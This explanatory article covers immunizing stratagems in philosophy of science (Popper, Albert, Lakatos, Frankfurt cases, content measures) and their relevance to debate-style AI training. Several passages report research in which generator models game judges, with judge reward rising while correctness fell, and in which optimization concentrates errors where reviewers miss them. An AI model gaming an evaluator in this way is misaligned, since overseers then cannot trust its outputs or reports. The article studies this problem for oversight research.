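# Immunizing stratagems when arguments are selected for surviving objections

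## What it means to select arguments by whether they survive objections

An immunizing stratagem is a change to a claim, or to its defense, that protects the claim from refutation without giving anyone better reason to believe it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper took the term from Hans Albert and used it for the ways defenders of a theory escape unwelcome evidence. The same moves appear wherever people judge arguments by how well they withstand criticism. They have recently become a practical concern in artificial intelligence, where researchers have language models write arguments, have other models attack them, and keep or reward the arguments that survive. An argument can survive because it is right or because its author has narrowed, reworded or complicated it until no objection succeeds, and the verdict alone does not show which.

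### Questions without an answer key

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most of philosophy qualifies, but mathematics does not, because a proof can settle the matter. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly defines conceptual research as research where neither experiments nor formal methods can help the evaluator in time. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no later answer shows who was right. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

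Some AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, falls into this category. Carlsmith's examples include attempts to formalize what an agent is, analyses of how a trained system might go wrong, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating such work, and points out that disagreements last longer in philosophy and politics than in the empirical sciences. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that physicists have also made bad judgments, widely accepting a luminiferous aether in the nineteenth century until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 forced them to drop it. They worry that alignment has no similarly safe way to correct mistakes, because researchers who wrongly conclude that a system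 is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

That leaves criticism, which is a sensible enough test because a bad argument usually has a defeater (a case, fact or inconsistency that would count against it), and a competent critic who looks hard will often find it. So when such a critic finds none, we should be more confident in the argument.

Cooper and colleagues add that people can rate an argument more easily than a conclusion, especially when they can see what it responds to. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of utility. People can see that Bob's objection is sensible without knowing whether utilitarianism is true, provided Alice has not already dealt with it. If she has explicitly limited her theory to finite cases, the objection becomes nearly irrelevant. Bob's objection then deserves a low rating,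 but that rating doesn't show how much less Alice is claiming in order to avoid it.

How strongly a critic's failure supports an argument also depends on where the argument came from. Carlsmith imagines an investigator who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is so detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the detail would prove very little. Similarly, a philosopher who writes down what she believes and then faces objections runs a real risk of being refuted, while someone who searches through a thousand drafts for one the critic cannot fault runs a much smaller risk, or none.

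### Generator, critic and judge

The process has three roles. A generator produces and revises arguments, a critic raises objections, and a judge decides whether each argument survived. At an academic journal, these are roughly the author, the referee and the editor. In AI research, all three can be language models, and one model can fill two of the roles.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows the steps in an experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers used mathematics problems so that they could compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers, but they kept those answers out of the debate training. The generator reads a problem and writes a solution. The critic reads both and writes a short case against the solution. In a longer version, the generator then writes a rebuttal. A weaker model, the judge, reads the exchange and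 votes eight times on whether the generator should win. If six votes favor the generator, it scores 0.75 and the critic scores 0.25. The training procedure uses these scores to adjust the model that plays both roles, but the judge never changes. This is a trained critic because it is optimized along with the generator, whereas a fixed critic would stay the same while the generator improved.

The research group behind Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* writes the ideal form of this game compactly. Let J(a, c) be the judge's score for argument a after reading objection c. The critic looks for the objection that makes the score as low as possible, and the generator looks for the argument whose lowest score is highest:

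best argument = argmax over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ]

The formula has no term for truth, so selection favors true arguments only if they tend to leave the critic with weaker objections and the judge can recognize a strong objection. Neither condition is guaranteed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that, on code and logic problems, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

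### Three ways to use the verdict

The simplest is best-of-n: draw n candidate arguments, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. The generator itself stays the same. Arcadia Alignment sampled pools of 50 solutions to a question, with 50 critiques of each, and calculated what best-of-n would pick from the pool. Rank the N answers in a pool from worst score to best. If the draws are independent and can repeat, the answer at rank r wins with probability

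(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

which is the chance that no draw beats it, minus the chance that every draw falls below it. In a pool of 50, the top-scoring answer therefore wins 2% of the time with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. Raising n is one way to raise the selection pressure, that is, how hard someone optimizes arguments for surviving.

People also use best-of-n when they try many versions of something and report the one that came out best. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models this in research as the maximum of K attempts, a gain that may not reappear if someone repeats the work, and suggests that K will grow as AI makes each attempt easier to make. The opponent that candidates face also matters. In the best-of-n procedure of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a preference model scored a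 debater's candidate arguments alongside a dummy opponent whose whole case was one sentence declaring its own answer the best. The winning argument had therefore outscored the other candidates without yet facing a serious objection.

With repeated revision, objections influence an argument while it is still being written. The generator writes a draft, the critic attacks it, and the generator rewrites it with the attack in view. This can repair a real fault, but it also shows the generator exactly what to avoid saying. The outcome then depends heavily on what the judge sees. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), which concerns writing tasks without checkable answers, compares several ways of rewarding a critic. In one, the judge sees the old and new drafts but not the critique, and gives 1 if the new draft is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse.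 This judge can't detect when a revision reads well but sidesteps the criticism. In another, the judge also sees the critique and assesses whether it identified a real weakness, whether that weakness improved, and whether the revision stayed faithful to the original instruction.

Reinforcement learning also changes the generator. The model writes many arguments, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what earned a high reward. No answer key is necessary. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) use as the reward the probability that an evaluating model answers yes to a question such as whether the reasoning is logically consistent. In best-of-n, a lucky evasion wins once and leaves the generator unchanged, but in reinforcement learning, an evasion rewarded on one question can become a habit on all of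 them. Arcadia Alignment says it cannot study this with its own best-of-n method, since tricks that work on the judge across many questions may emerge only in training.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control, which Strathern later generalized into its familiar form. Here the measure is the judge's verdict that an argument survived the critic, and people want that verdict to track whether the argument is sound. When anyone uses the verdict to select or revise arguments, or for training, the verdict replaces soundness as the target.

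Kenton and colleagues saw this in the version of their experiment that had no critic. On problems outside the training set, the judge's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They could detect the fall only because the math problems had an answer key. Philosophy has no answer key, so researchers there could measure only the judge's reward.

This can happen even if the generator is honest. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that the gap between a measure and its goal widens under optimization pressure and is a property of the measure, whatever the optimizer intends. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that when AI agents doing research are optimized for human approval, their remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

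Harder selection can still improve results, though. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a measured score as an imperfect proxy for the true goal and examines what happens at the highest scores. If extreme values of the goal are common enough relative to extreme errors, harder selection keeps finding better things. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the link between score and goal fades to nothing among the top scorers, and in the worst case harder selection lowers the quality of what it picks. It is unclear where philosophical arguments fall on this scale. There is some reason to worry, because a fluent writer can easily produce vagueness and padding, while sound arguments on a hard question may be rare however many drafts are written.

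### Could Jones have done otherwise?

The same process occurs among people in a dispute about free will. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Frankfurt (1969) used the name "principle of alternate possibilities" for the claim that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Most people find this obvious. If a bully forces Kurt to steal a classmate's lunch, for example, we stop blaming Kurt. The principle matters because, if the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do, nobody could have done otherwise, and the principle then implies that nobody is responsible for anything.

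Frankfurt thought the principle was false and built a counterexample. In his first version, Jones decides to do something, then receives a terrible threat meant to make him do exactly that, and does it for his original reasons. Frankfurt saw the likely objection that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, and he changed the example instead of arguing the point. In the new version, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal this, so he watches and will step in only if Jones is about to decide on something else. He will then use whatever it takes, whether a threat, a potion, hypnosis, or direct control of Jones's brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black contributed nothing to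 what happened.

Think of a defender of the principle as the generator, Frankfurt as the critic and the readers of the journal as the judge. The defender has several ways to keep the principle alive:

- Shrink the claim: in ordinary circumstances, without people like Black around, a person is responsible only if they could have done otherwise.
- Patch it: a person is responsible only if they could have done otherwise, except where an intervener who stayed idle closed off the alternatives.
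- Redefine "could": Jones could have done otherwise, because he kept the general ability to choose differently and Black never touched it.
- Make it unassailable: if Jones really is responsible, he must have had some alternative, even if nobody can find it.
- Bury it in premises: the principle follows from forty numbered claims about agency, causation and time, and no critic has refuted them all.

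Philosophers defend careful versions of some of these replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses the restriction to ordinary circumstances as a serious option. Its supporters can say that the idea of responsibility comes from everyday practice, and that the principle might still be good enough for daily use, as Newton's physics is. Critics answer that alternatives would then merely accompany responsibility, and we would learn little from them about what it is. Another of these replies is to read "could" as meaning a general ability. A healthy driver stranded miles from any car has the general ability to drive but cannot drive there and then. Philosophers of action relied on this distinction long before anyone used it against Frankfurt. It remains open whether people had this general ability in mind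 when they first found the principle obvious.

Other defenders keep the principle as it is and attack the counterexample. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, then anyone who thinks such guarantees rule out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's supporters have answered with more elaborate stories, and the encyclopedia reports that not much consensus has emerged. Philosophers also don't always take the side that would help their own view. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* concludes that Frankfurt's stories should not change our minds, though it comes from a compatibilist, someone who thinks responsibility can coexist with determinism and who might therefore welcome his result.

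Critics can make their arguments flexible too. Frankfurt leaves Black's method open on purpose, so that Black can bring about whatever a defender means by "could not have done otherwise". A reader who dislikes the human manipulator may replace him with a machine or blind natural forces. Frankfurt also offers a repaired principle, that a person is not responsible for an act if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. He includes "only" because he found the version without it unacceptable.

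Patches can differ in merit even when they have the same form. Martin Luther, as the story goes, told the emperor that he could do no other than refuse to recant, and people admire him for it. Defenders of the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise reply by adding a clause, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle. The clause says that a person can also be responsible if they acted from a character they had partly formed through earlier acts, when they could have done otherwise. We need the same thought to explain why we blame a man who drinks willingly, loses control and punches somebody, since he could have stayed sober. So the clause has a use beyond Luther's case, even if it may look like an exception made to fit him. The clause about idle interveners is needed only for stories about idle interveners. Both clauses are exceptions that rescue the principle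 from a counterexample, so a judge who went by form alone would have to accept both or reject both.

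## Popper's account of escapes from refutation

Karl Popper considered how to tell good patches from bad ones in physics decades before Frankfurt's Jones example. His book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in Vienna in the autumn of 1934, proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. Popper accepted the obvious objection that a determined defender can save any theory from any observation, and his account of escapes from refutation starts from it.

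### How a defender can save any theory

The objection came from conventionalism, a school that Popper associated with Henri Poincaré, Pierre Duhem and Hugo Dingler. Conventionalists think people lay down the laws of nature much as they lay down definitions. For example, we call a clock accurate only if its movement satisfies the laws of mechanics we have already adopted, so if a clock seems to contradict those laws, we conclude that the clock is inaccurate. In *Falsifiability*, the chapter of his book that deals with escapes, Popper grants that this position is defensible and unlikely to be found inconsistent. He rejects it because he has a different aim for science. He hopes to learn something new when an experiment goes against the reigning theory, while conventionalists want to explain the discrepancy away.

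Popper lists four ways to escape refutation. One is to add an ad hoc hypothesis, whose sole purpose is to remove the conflict with the evidence. Another is to alter a definition. The philosopher Cornelius treated melting at about 335°C as part of the meaning of "lead", so a metal that resembled lead in every other respect but had a different melting point would not be lead. No experiment could then contradict the statement that lead melts at about 335°C. Popper answers that the scientific claim concerns an element with a certain atomic structure, whatever people call it, and that this claim could turn out false.

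A defender can also doubt the experimenter, either by dismissing the observation as badly supported or unscientific or by accusing the experimenter of lying. Popper thinks physicists are sometimes right to do this, as with reports of occult phenomena. As a last resort, the defender can doubt the theorist, who may not be clever enough to see how the theory fits the facts. Dingler, for example, believed that someone would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. A person who believes this can tell every doubter to wait for the derivation.

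Since these moves are always available, Popper concludes that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether it is refutable. One physicist may treat a set of equations as a risky description of the world, while another treats the same equations as definitions. They differ in what they do when an experimental result conflicts with the equations.

People still object to Popper that theories can escape refutation. Forrester, in *Popper vs Conventionalism*, replies to one such objection by quoting an early passage of Popper's book, which concedes that a person could refuse to acknowledge any falsifying experience without contradicting himself. Popper answers by defining the empirical method as one that excludes such escapes. He compares the method to a fierce struggle for survival that selects the fittest theory. But such a struggle favors good theories only if evasion does not help a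 theory survive, so he needed rules against evasion.

### The rules

Popper's main rule is that scientists should accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system rules out more than it did before. His example of a good addition is Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom to share the same quantum state and so rules out many arrangements that physicists would otherwise have had to allow. He makes an exception for small assumptions about particular events, such as the guess that a single reading nobody can repeat was a mistake, because he regards them as harmless.

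Popper also has a rule for each of the other moves. Scientists may change a definition if the change is useful, but they must then re-examine the system as if it were new, and they may not change how they use words such as "movement" or "position" without saying so. They should either accept an experiment that others can check or reject it because of counter-experiments. They can disregard a mere promise that somebody will find the missing derivation later.

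Applying Popper's rules requires comparing the theory before the change with the theory after it, so a judge who sees only the last draft of an argument cannot apply them.

### Albert's word

Popper called these moves conventionalist stratagems. The name is awkward, because most people who use the stratagems have never heard of conventionalism. Hans Albert, a German philosopher who did much to spread Popper's ideas in the German-speaking world, suggested a better one in the 1960s when he complained that economists were immunizing their models against experience. For example, one economic law is that people buy less of a good when its price rises, other things being equal. If nobody specifies the other things, an economist can respond to any case in which sales and prices rise together by saying that something else must have changed. Popper adopted the word "immunizing" and credited Albert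 with it.

By 1974 Popper was applying the term to Marxism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought Marxism had begun with definite predictions that capitalism would destroy itself and that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When events went otherwise, its supporters blamed counter-revolutionaries without specifying which actions were responsible or what people should now expect. Popper wrote that Marxism had "immunized itself". He thought psychoanalysis, by contrast, had been irrefutable from the start, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. This difference matters when judging arguments, because a reader can sometimes spot an irrefutable claim by inspecting it, but needs to know what a claim used to be to see that it has become irrefutable.

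### Neptune and the shrinking apparatus

Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. Rather than give up the laws, Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and used the laws to work out where it must be. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846. The supposed planet rescued Newton's theory from a failed prediction, as an ad hoc hypothesis would, but it also gave astronomers a new way to test the theory, because finding no planet in the predicted place would now have been a problem for it.

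Leverrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also drifted in a way that Newton's laws did not explain, and proposed a planet even closer to the Sun. Nobody found it, and Einstein eventually explained the drift with general relativity. By Popper's rule, proposing this planet was as legitimate as proposing Neptune. Defenders who satisfy the rule have taken a fair risk, but they are often wrong.

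Popper's example of a bad addition comes from the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v, and light travels through it at speed c, a beam sent out and back along an arm of length L takes a time that depends on the arm's direction:

along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

If light travels through a stationary ether, a round trip along the Earth's motion should take slightly longer than one of equal length across it. Michelson and Morley looked for this difference in 1887 by rotating an apparatus with two arms at right angles, and did not find it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that moving bodies shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). This shrinkage would make the two times equal, so the apparatus would show no difference.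 In 1934 Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement between theory and experiment. He thought physics advanced only with relativity, which predicted new effects.

He was wrong about the consequences. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that a different experiment could test the contraction. Suppose that the two arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂. Even if everything shrinks as Lorentz said, the travel times still differ by

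(2/c)(L₁ − L₂) / √(1 − v²/c²)

and this depends on v. The Earth's speed through the ether should change as the planet spins and circles the Sun, so the interference pattern should slowly shift. Kennedy and Thorndike had looked for the shift and reported in 1932 that it was absent. The contraction hypothesis, taken alone, was therefore testable, and it failed the test. Popper accepted the correction. In a later note to the chapter he calls his statement a mistake, but adds that the hypothesis is less testable than special relativity and so may still illustrate degrees of being ad hoc.

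Philosophers still argue about the case. Giovanelli, in *Lorentz Contraction Vs. Einstein Contraction*, traces Grünbaum's defense back to Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the contraction in Lorentz's theory and the one in Einstein's. *Independent Testability* (online 2022) disputes whether Kennedy and Thorndike provided a separate test. It argues that, given the practical limits of their experiment, they could not have tested the ether theory without contraction, and that if we ignore those limits, the experiment becomes another version of Michelson and Morley's.

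Popper called Lorentz's contraction hypothesis untestable two years after Kennedy and Thorndike published what looks like a test of it. Critics who cannot think of a defeater may conclude too quickly that none exists. The example also fits Popper's own rule less well than he supposed. Adding contraction to the ether theory changed the outcome it ruled out from the result Michelson and Morley got to the one they had expected, so it is not obvious that the theory became less testable.

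### Which assumption failed?

Scientists never derive a prediction from one theory alone. Suppose a theory T and further assumptions A₁, ..., Aₙ together imply an observation O, but O does not occur. It follows only that at least one of T, A₁, ..., Aₙ is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. The further assumptions range from the absence of human error to the theories behind the measuring instruments. Defenders who blame one of these instead of the theory may well be right, so it seems unfair to accuse them of evasion.

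Popper replies that defenders may blame an assumption, provided its replacement yields new predictions that could fail. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) turns this into a procedure in which scientists try replacing the theory, then the assumption, then perhaps both, and keep the change that adds the most confirmed content. He gives the example of William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number of hydrogen weights. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, and for most of a century this looked like an excuse, although it led them to improve purification methods. Then Ernest Rutherford's school found that chemically identical atoms can differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of such atoms, so Prout's followers were right to suspect a mixture, but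 chemists could not separate it by chemical means.

### Patience with young theories

Cases like Prout's led Lakatos to think that Popper was too quick to reject theories. In his lectures, Lakatos told a story about a planet that strays from its Newtonian path. The Newtonian proposes a small unseen planet and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. When the telescope shows nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and sends up a satellite. When the satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments. He never doubts Newton's theory. If one of these searches succeeds, everyone will celebrate a triumph, and Lakatos thinks they will be right, because each step made a new, checkable claim.

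Lakatos therefore judges a whole research program, a series of theories with a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they change as needed. The program is progressive if each change adds content and the new predictions come true at least occasionally. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate contrary evidence. He asks critics to be lenient with young programs, since Newton's own theory faced many counterexamples at first. Popper himself had written in 1940 that scientists who drop a theory at the first difficulty never find out what it can do.

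Lakatos sets no deadline, and his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend complained that a standard without a deadline rules nothing out. In 1870, for example, nobody could have told whether Prout's followers were patient or stubborn. But a judge of arguments can already use one of Lakatos's two conditions, because a careful reader can see at once whether a revision makes any new prediction. Finding out whether that prediction comes true, as the other condition requires, may take decades.

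In his essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos uses the same conditions to separate three complaints that people make when they call a hypothesis ad hoc:

- It predicts nothing new. Lakatos's example is Galileo's theory that earthly objects naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that earlier theories had allowed.
- It predicts something new, but every new prediction fails, as happened to a 1924 theory of radiation by Bohr, Kramers and Slater.
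- It makes new predictions, and some succeed, but it has no connection to any larger idea. Lakatos puts Planck's radiation formula of 1900 here, so even a very important result can be ad hoc in this sense.

Only the first of these is a charge of immunization, because a person who makes a wrong prediction has exposed the theory to refutation.

### Is there any such thing as avoiding a refutation?

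Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, argues that the idea of avoiding refutation is incoherent. He takes "refute" in its ordinary sense of proving false, so a critic refutes a claim only by showing that something the critic knows entails its falsity. If a critic has done this, the claim is false and its defender cannot change that, and if no critic has, there is no refutation to avoid. Bamford thinks Popper went wrong partly by confusing sentences with the propositions they express. Someone who redefines "lead" keeps the sentence about its melting point, but the proposition it used to express is as true or false as it was before.

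Popper's main example is the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers knew very little about the space beyond Uranus. They had assumed for convenience, with no good reason to believe it, that the known bodies were the only ones affecting Uranus's orbit. The failed prediction therefore did not refute Newton's law, even provisionally, so Leverrier and Adams had no refutation to escape. Nor did they need the dogmatism that Lakatos thought science depends on. They could suppose that the assumption was false for the sake of a calculation, without firmly believing that it was.

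Bamford is right that nobody can undo a proof, but we can use his terms to describe an objectionable move that defenders can still make. They abandon one proposition, take up another, and claim for the new one the credit people had given the old one. The switch is easy to miss when the sentence stays the same. It is a bigger danger in philosophy than in astronomy, because a philosophical objection seldom proves anything. It usually gives people a reason to believe a claim less, and a defender can avoid that without having to undo a proof.

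Bamford also denies that a loss of content is a fault in itself. This is a serious challenge to Popper's rule, since someone who has claimed too much should claim less.

### Claims that no observation can touch

Popper's rule compares the possible observations that theories rule out, but few philosophical claims rule out any. He did think that every system, empirical or not, must be consistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a contradictory system does not single out any statement as false. An inconsistency therefore counts against a philosophical theory just as it does against a physical one. Consistency is a weak requirement, though, since plenty of bad philosophy meets it.

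In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) discusses philosophical theories that cannot be refuted. One of his examples is determinism, the view that the present state of the world completely fixes its future. No observation could refute either determinism or indeterminism. Since they cannot both be true, being irrefutable is no sign of being true. Popper thinks people can still criticize such a theory by asking whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve, whether a rival does better, whether it only moves the problem elsewhere, and whether it conflicts with something we need for solving other problems. Kant, for instance, accepted determinism because he was convinced that Newton's physics was certain, and a critic can attack that reason without observing human choices.

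We can now put defeaters in the place of possible observations. In philosophy these include imagined cases like Frankfurt's, inconsistencies, and conflicts with other things that we have good reason to believe. Popper's rule then becomes:

*A revision is legitimate if it answers the objection and exposes the claim to at least as many defeaters as before.*

This requires slightly less than Popper did, because he wanted testability to increase. A philosopher who fixes a fault in a claim without losing anything has done nothing wrong, even if the new claim is no bolder than the old one.

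The rule is stricter than it looks. Some defenders of the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise exempt people like Luther, who act from a character they partly formed themselves. On its own, this clause fails the rule, because a bare exception can only remove defeaters. It does better if the defenders add a general claim, such as that people are responsible for whatever follows from a character they freely helped to form. Critics can test that claim against new cases, such as a boy of fourteen who freely decides to imitate his tougher friends and cannot know that this will make him callous at forty. If we hesitate to blame the man, that counts against the claim. Defenders have no similar claim to add to the clause about idle interveners. The most natural candidate is that something that played no part in an action cannot affect who is responsible for it, but this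 is close to Frankfurt's own reason for rejecting the principle.

Lakatos noticed that a scientist can cheat by attaching an unrelated testable statement to a theory to raise its content. A philosopher could likewise add a testable claim about the moons of Jupiter to a theory of free will. The new defeaters must therefore count against the claim that the critic attacked. Lakatos admitted that he could exclude such additions only by requiring some closer connection between the parts of a theory, and a judge will need some discretion in deciding what counts as one.

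Philosophers can also doubt the experimenter, by saying that our reaction to an imagined case against their theory is unreliable. Sometimes that is true, especially if the case is bizarre. Popper's demand for counter-experiments suggests testing the claim by changing the details that supposedly mislead us and seeing whether people still react the same way. A defender who dismisses every unwelcome reaction, and never says which ones would count, has left nothing that could defeat the theory.

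That leaves Bamford's point that it can be right to claim less. In the exchange Cooper and colleagues imagine, Alice limits utilitarianism to finite cases after Bob raises the problem of infinite utility. Her new theory has fewer defeaters, so her revision fails the test. She may still be right to make it, because the narrower theory could be true even if the broader one is false. But she has conceded Bob's objection rather than answered it. A judge should record that the original theory lost, and should give the narrower one only as much credit as its own arguments justify.

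## Measuring how much a claim says

When Alice limits utilitarianism to finite cases, she clearly claims less than before, but it is harder to say how much less. A claim about ten cases might shrink to nine of them, to most of them or to some of them. Each change is a retreat, meaning a move to a weaker claim than the one criticized, but the retreats differ greatly in size, so a judge needs some way to compare them.

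### Content as what a claim rules out

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper defines the empirical content of a statement as the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observation reports that would contradict it. He illustrates the idea with four claims about bodies that move in closed orbits:

- All heavenly bodies move in circles.
- All planets move in circles.
- All heavenly bodies move in ellipses.
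- All planets move in ellipses.

The claim that all heavenly bodies move in circles implies three weaker claims: that all planets move in circles, that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses (since a circle is a kind of ellipse), and that all planets move in ellipses. Anything that refutes one of these also refutes the original claim. A defender can weaken the original by limiting it to planets or by allowing any ellipse. It is unclear which retreat is larger. A planet on an elongated ellipse would refute the claim that all planets move in circles but not the claim that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses, while a comet on an egg-shaped path would refute the second but not the first.

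Popper compares classes of falsifiers by inclusion, so one claim says more than another if it rules out everything the other does and something else as well. If each rules out something that the other allows, this method does not rank them. He does not count falsifiers, because every theory that rules out anything rules out infinitely many things. If a theory forbids an event, it also forbids that event together with rain in Vienna, and so on.

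Claims that say more are less likely to be true. Popper gives the example of a forecast of rain on Friday and fine weather on Saturday, which says more than a forecast of rain on Friday alone and can be wrong in more ways. He concluded that scientists who want to learn more about the world cannot also aim for highly probable theories. An arguer who only wants to avoid refutation can lower the risk by saying less.

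### Bits

Logicians have tried to measure content numerically. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, used languages so simple that they could list every possible state of the world. In their example, a census records whether each of three people is male or female, and young or old. Each person has four possible descriptions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states. The statement that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman rules out sixty of these states and leaves four open.

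Let P(a) be the probability that statement a is true before anyone looks at the evidence. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define two measures:

cont(a) = 1 − P(a)

inf(a) = −log₂ P(a)

A statement's cont is the total probability of the states it rules out. Its inf is measured in bits and rises by one each time the statement's probability halves. If the 64 states are equally likely, the census statement has a cont of 60/64, or about 0.94, and an inf of 4 bits, one for each yes-or-no fact it reports.

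They needed two measures because people's intuitions about information conflict. Suppose someone hears a series of unrelated reports, each as likely to be true as false. The first rules out half the possibilities, the second rules out half of what remains, and so on, so the first three reports add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to cont. But the third report seems to tell the listener as much as the first, and by inf each adds one bit.

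Now take ten independent cases, each as likely as not to have some feature. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes.

| Claim | Outcomes it allows | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten have the feature | 1 | 0.999 | 10 bits |
| At least nine have it | 11 | 0.989 | 6.5 bits |
| Most have it (six or more) | 386 | 0.623 | 1.4 bits |
| Some have it (at least one) | 1,023 | 0.001 | 0.001 bits |

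A defender who retreats from "all ten" to "at least nine" loses about 1% by cont but about a third by inf, because the new claim allows eleven outcomes instead of one. Inf is more useful for judging retreats from bold claims, since cont puts all bold claims close to 1. Retreating to "most" gives up about 86% of the original ten bits, though it may sound like a modest concession. "Some" rules out only the outcome where no case has the feature.

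A claim also has more content if the defender identifies the exception. "The first nine all have it" allows only two outcomes, so it carries nine bits, compared with 6.5 for "at least nine". Leaving the exception open removes another 2.5 bits and lets the defender wait to see which case the critic attacks.

Once the critic has found a counterexample, the judge should ask what the revised claim adds to it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel measure this by replacing P(a), the probability of the claim a, with the probability of a given what the listener already knows. Suppose the critic shows that the seventh case lacks the feature, and the defender now says that all the cases have it except the seventh, which does not. This claim again allows only one outcome and carries ten bits, but one of them came from the critic, so the defender has added nine. A defender who instead retreats to saying that most of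 the cases have the feature adds only about two bits.

### Where the numbers fail

These figures depend on the probabilities we start with. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also consider a measure that treats every total from zero to ten as equally likely. "All ten" then has a probability of 1/11 and carries only 3.5 bits, "at least nine" carries 2.5, and retreating from the first claim to the second loses one bit instead of 3.5. A good reason to prefer this measure is that it allows us to learn from experience. Finding the feature in nine cases raises the probability that the tenth has it to 10/11, whereas that probability stays at 1/2 if all 1,024 outcomes are equally likely.

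How much a claim says also depends on the language used to state it. "The ball is red" carries one bit in a language that divides colors only into red and not red and treats the two as equally likely, but three bits in a language with eight equally likely colors. Popper thought that any single scale for all statements must be partly arbitrary. He mentions the claims that all adult men are more than two feet high and that all are less than nine feet high. To say which rules out more, we would have to decide how much each range of heights counts, which logic alone does not settle.

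We can rank some claims by content more reliably than we can measure their content in numbers. If one claim follows from another, it cannot have more content than the other, whichever probabilities we choose. "At least nine" follows from "all ten", so it has less content on both measures, although the size of the difference depends on the measure.

Irrelevant additions can also easily inflate the number of bits. "At least nine of the cases have the feature, and these four coins landed heads" carries about 10.5 bits, more than "all ten have it". Lakatos worried about this kind of padding in science. Comparison by inclusion handles it better, because it does not rank the padded claim above the original when the padded claim allows one case to lack the feature and the original did not.

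A contradiction rules out every possibility, so it gets the maximum score on both measures, 1 on cont and infinity on inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this, and remark that a self-contradictory sentence is "too informative to be true". They were measuring how much a sentence says, whether or not it is true or worth saying, so a judge should never treat a high score alone as a merit.

Other philosophers have wanted a measure that takes truth into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes Luciano Floridi's proposal that only true statements carry information, so contradictions carry none, and that true statements are more informative the more exactly they fit the actual situation. But applying this measure requires already knowing the actual situation, which nobody does on conceptual questions.

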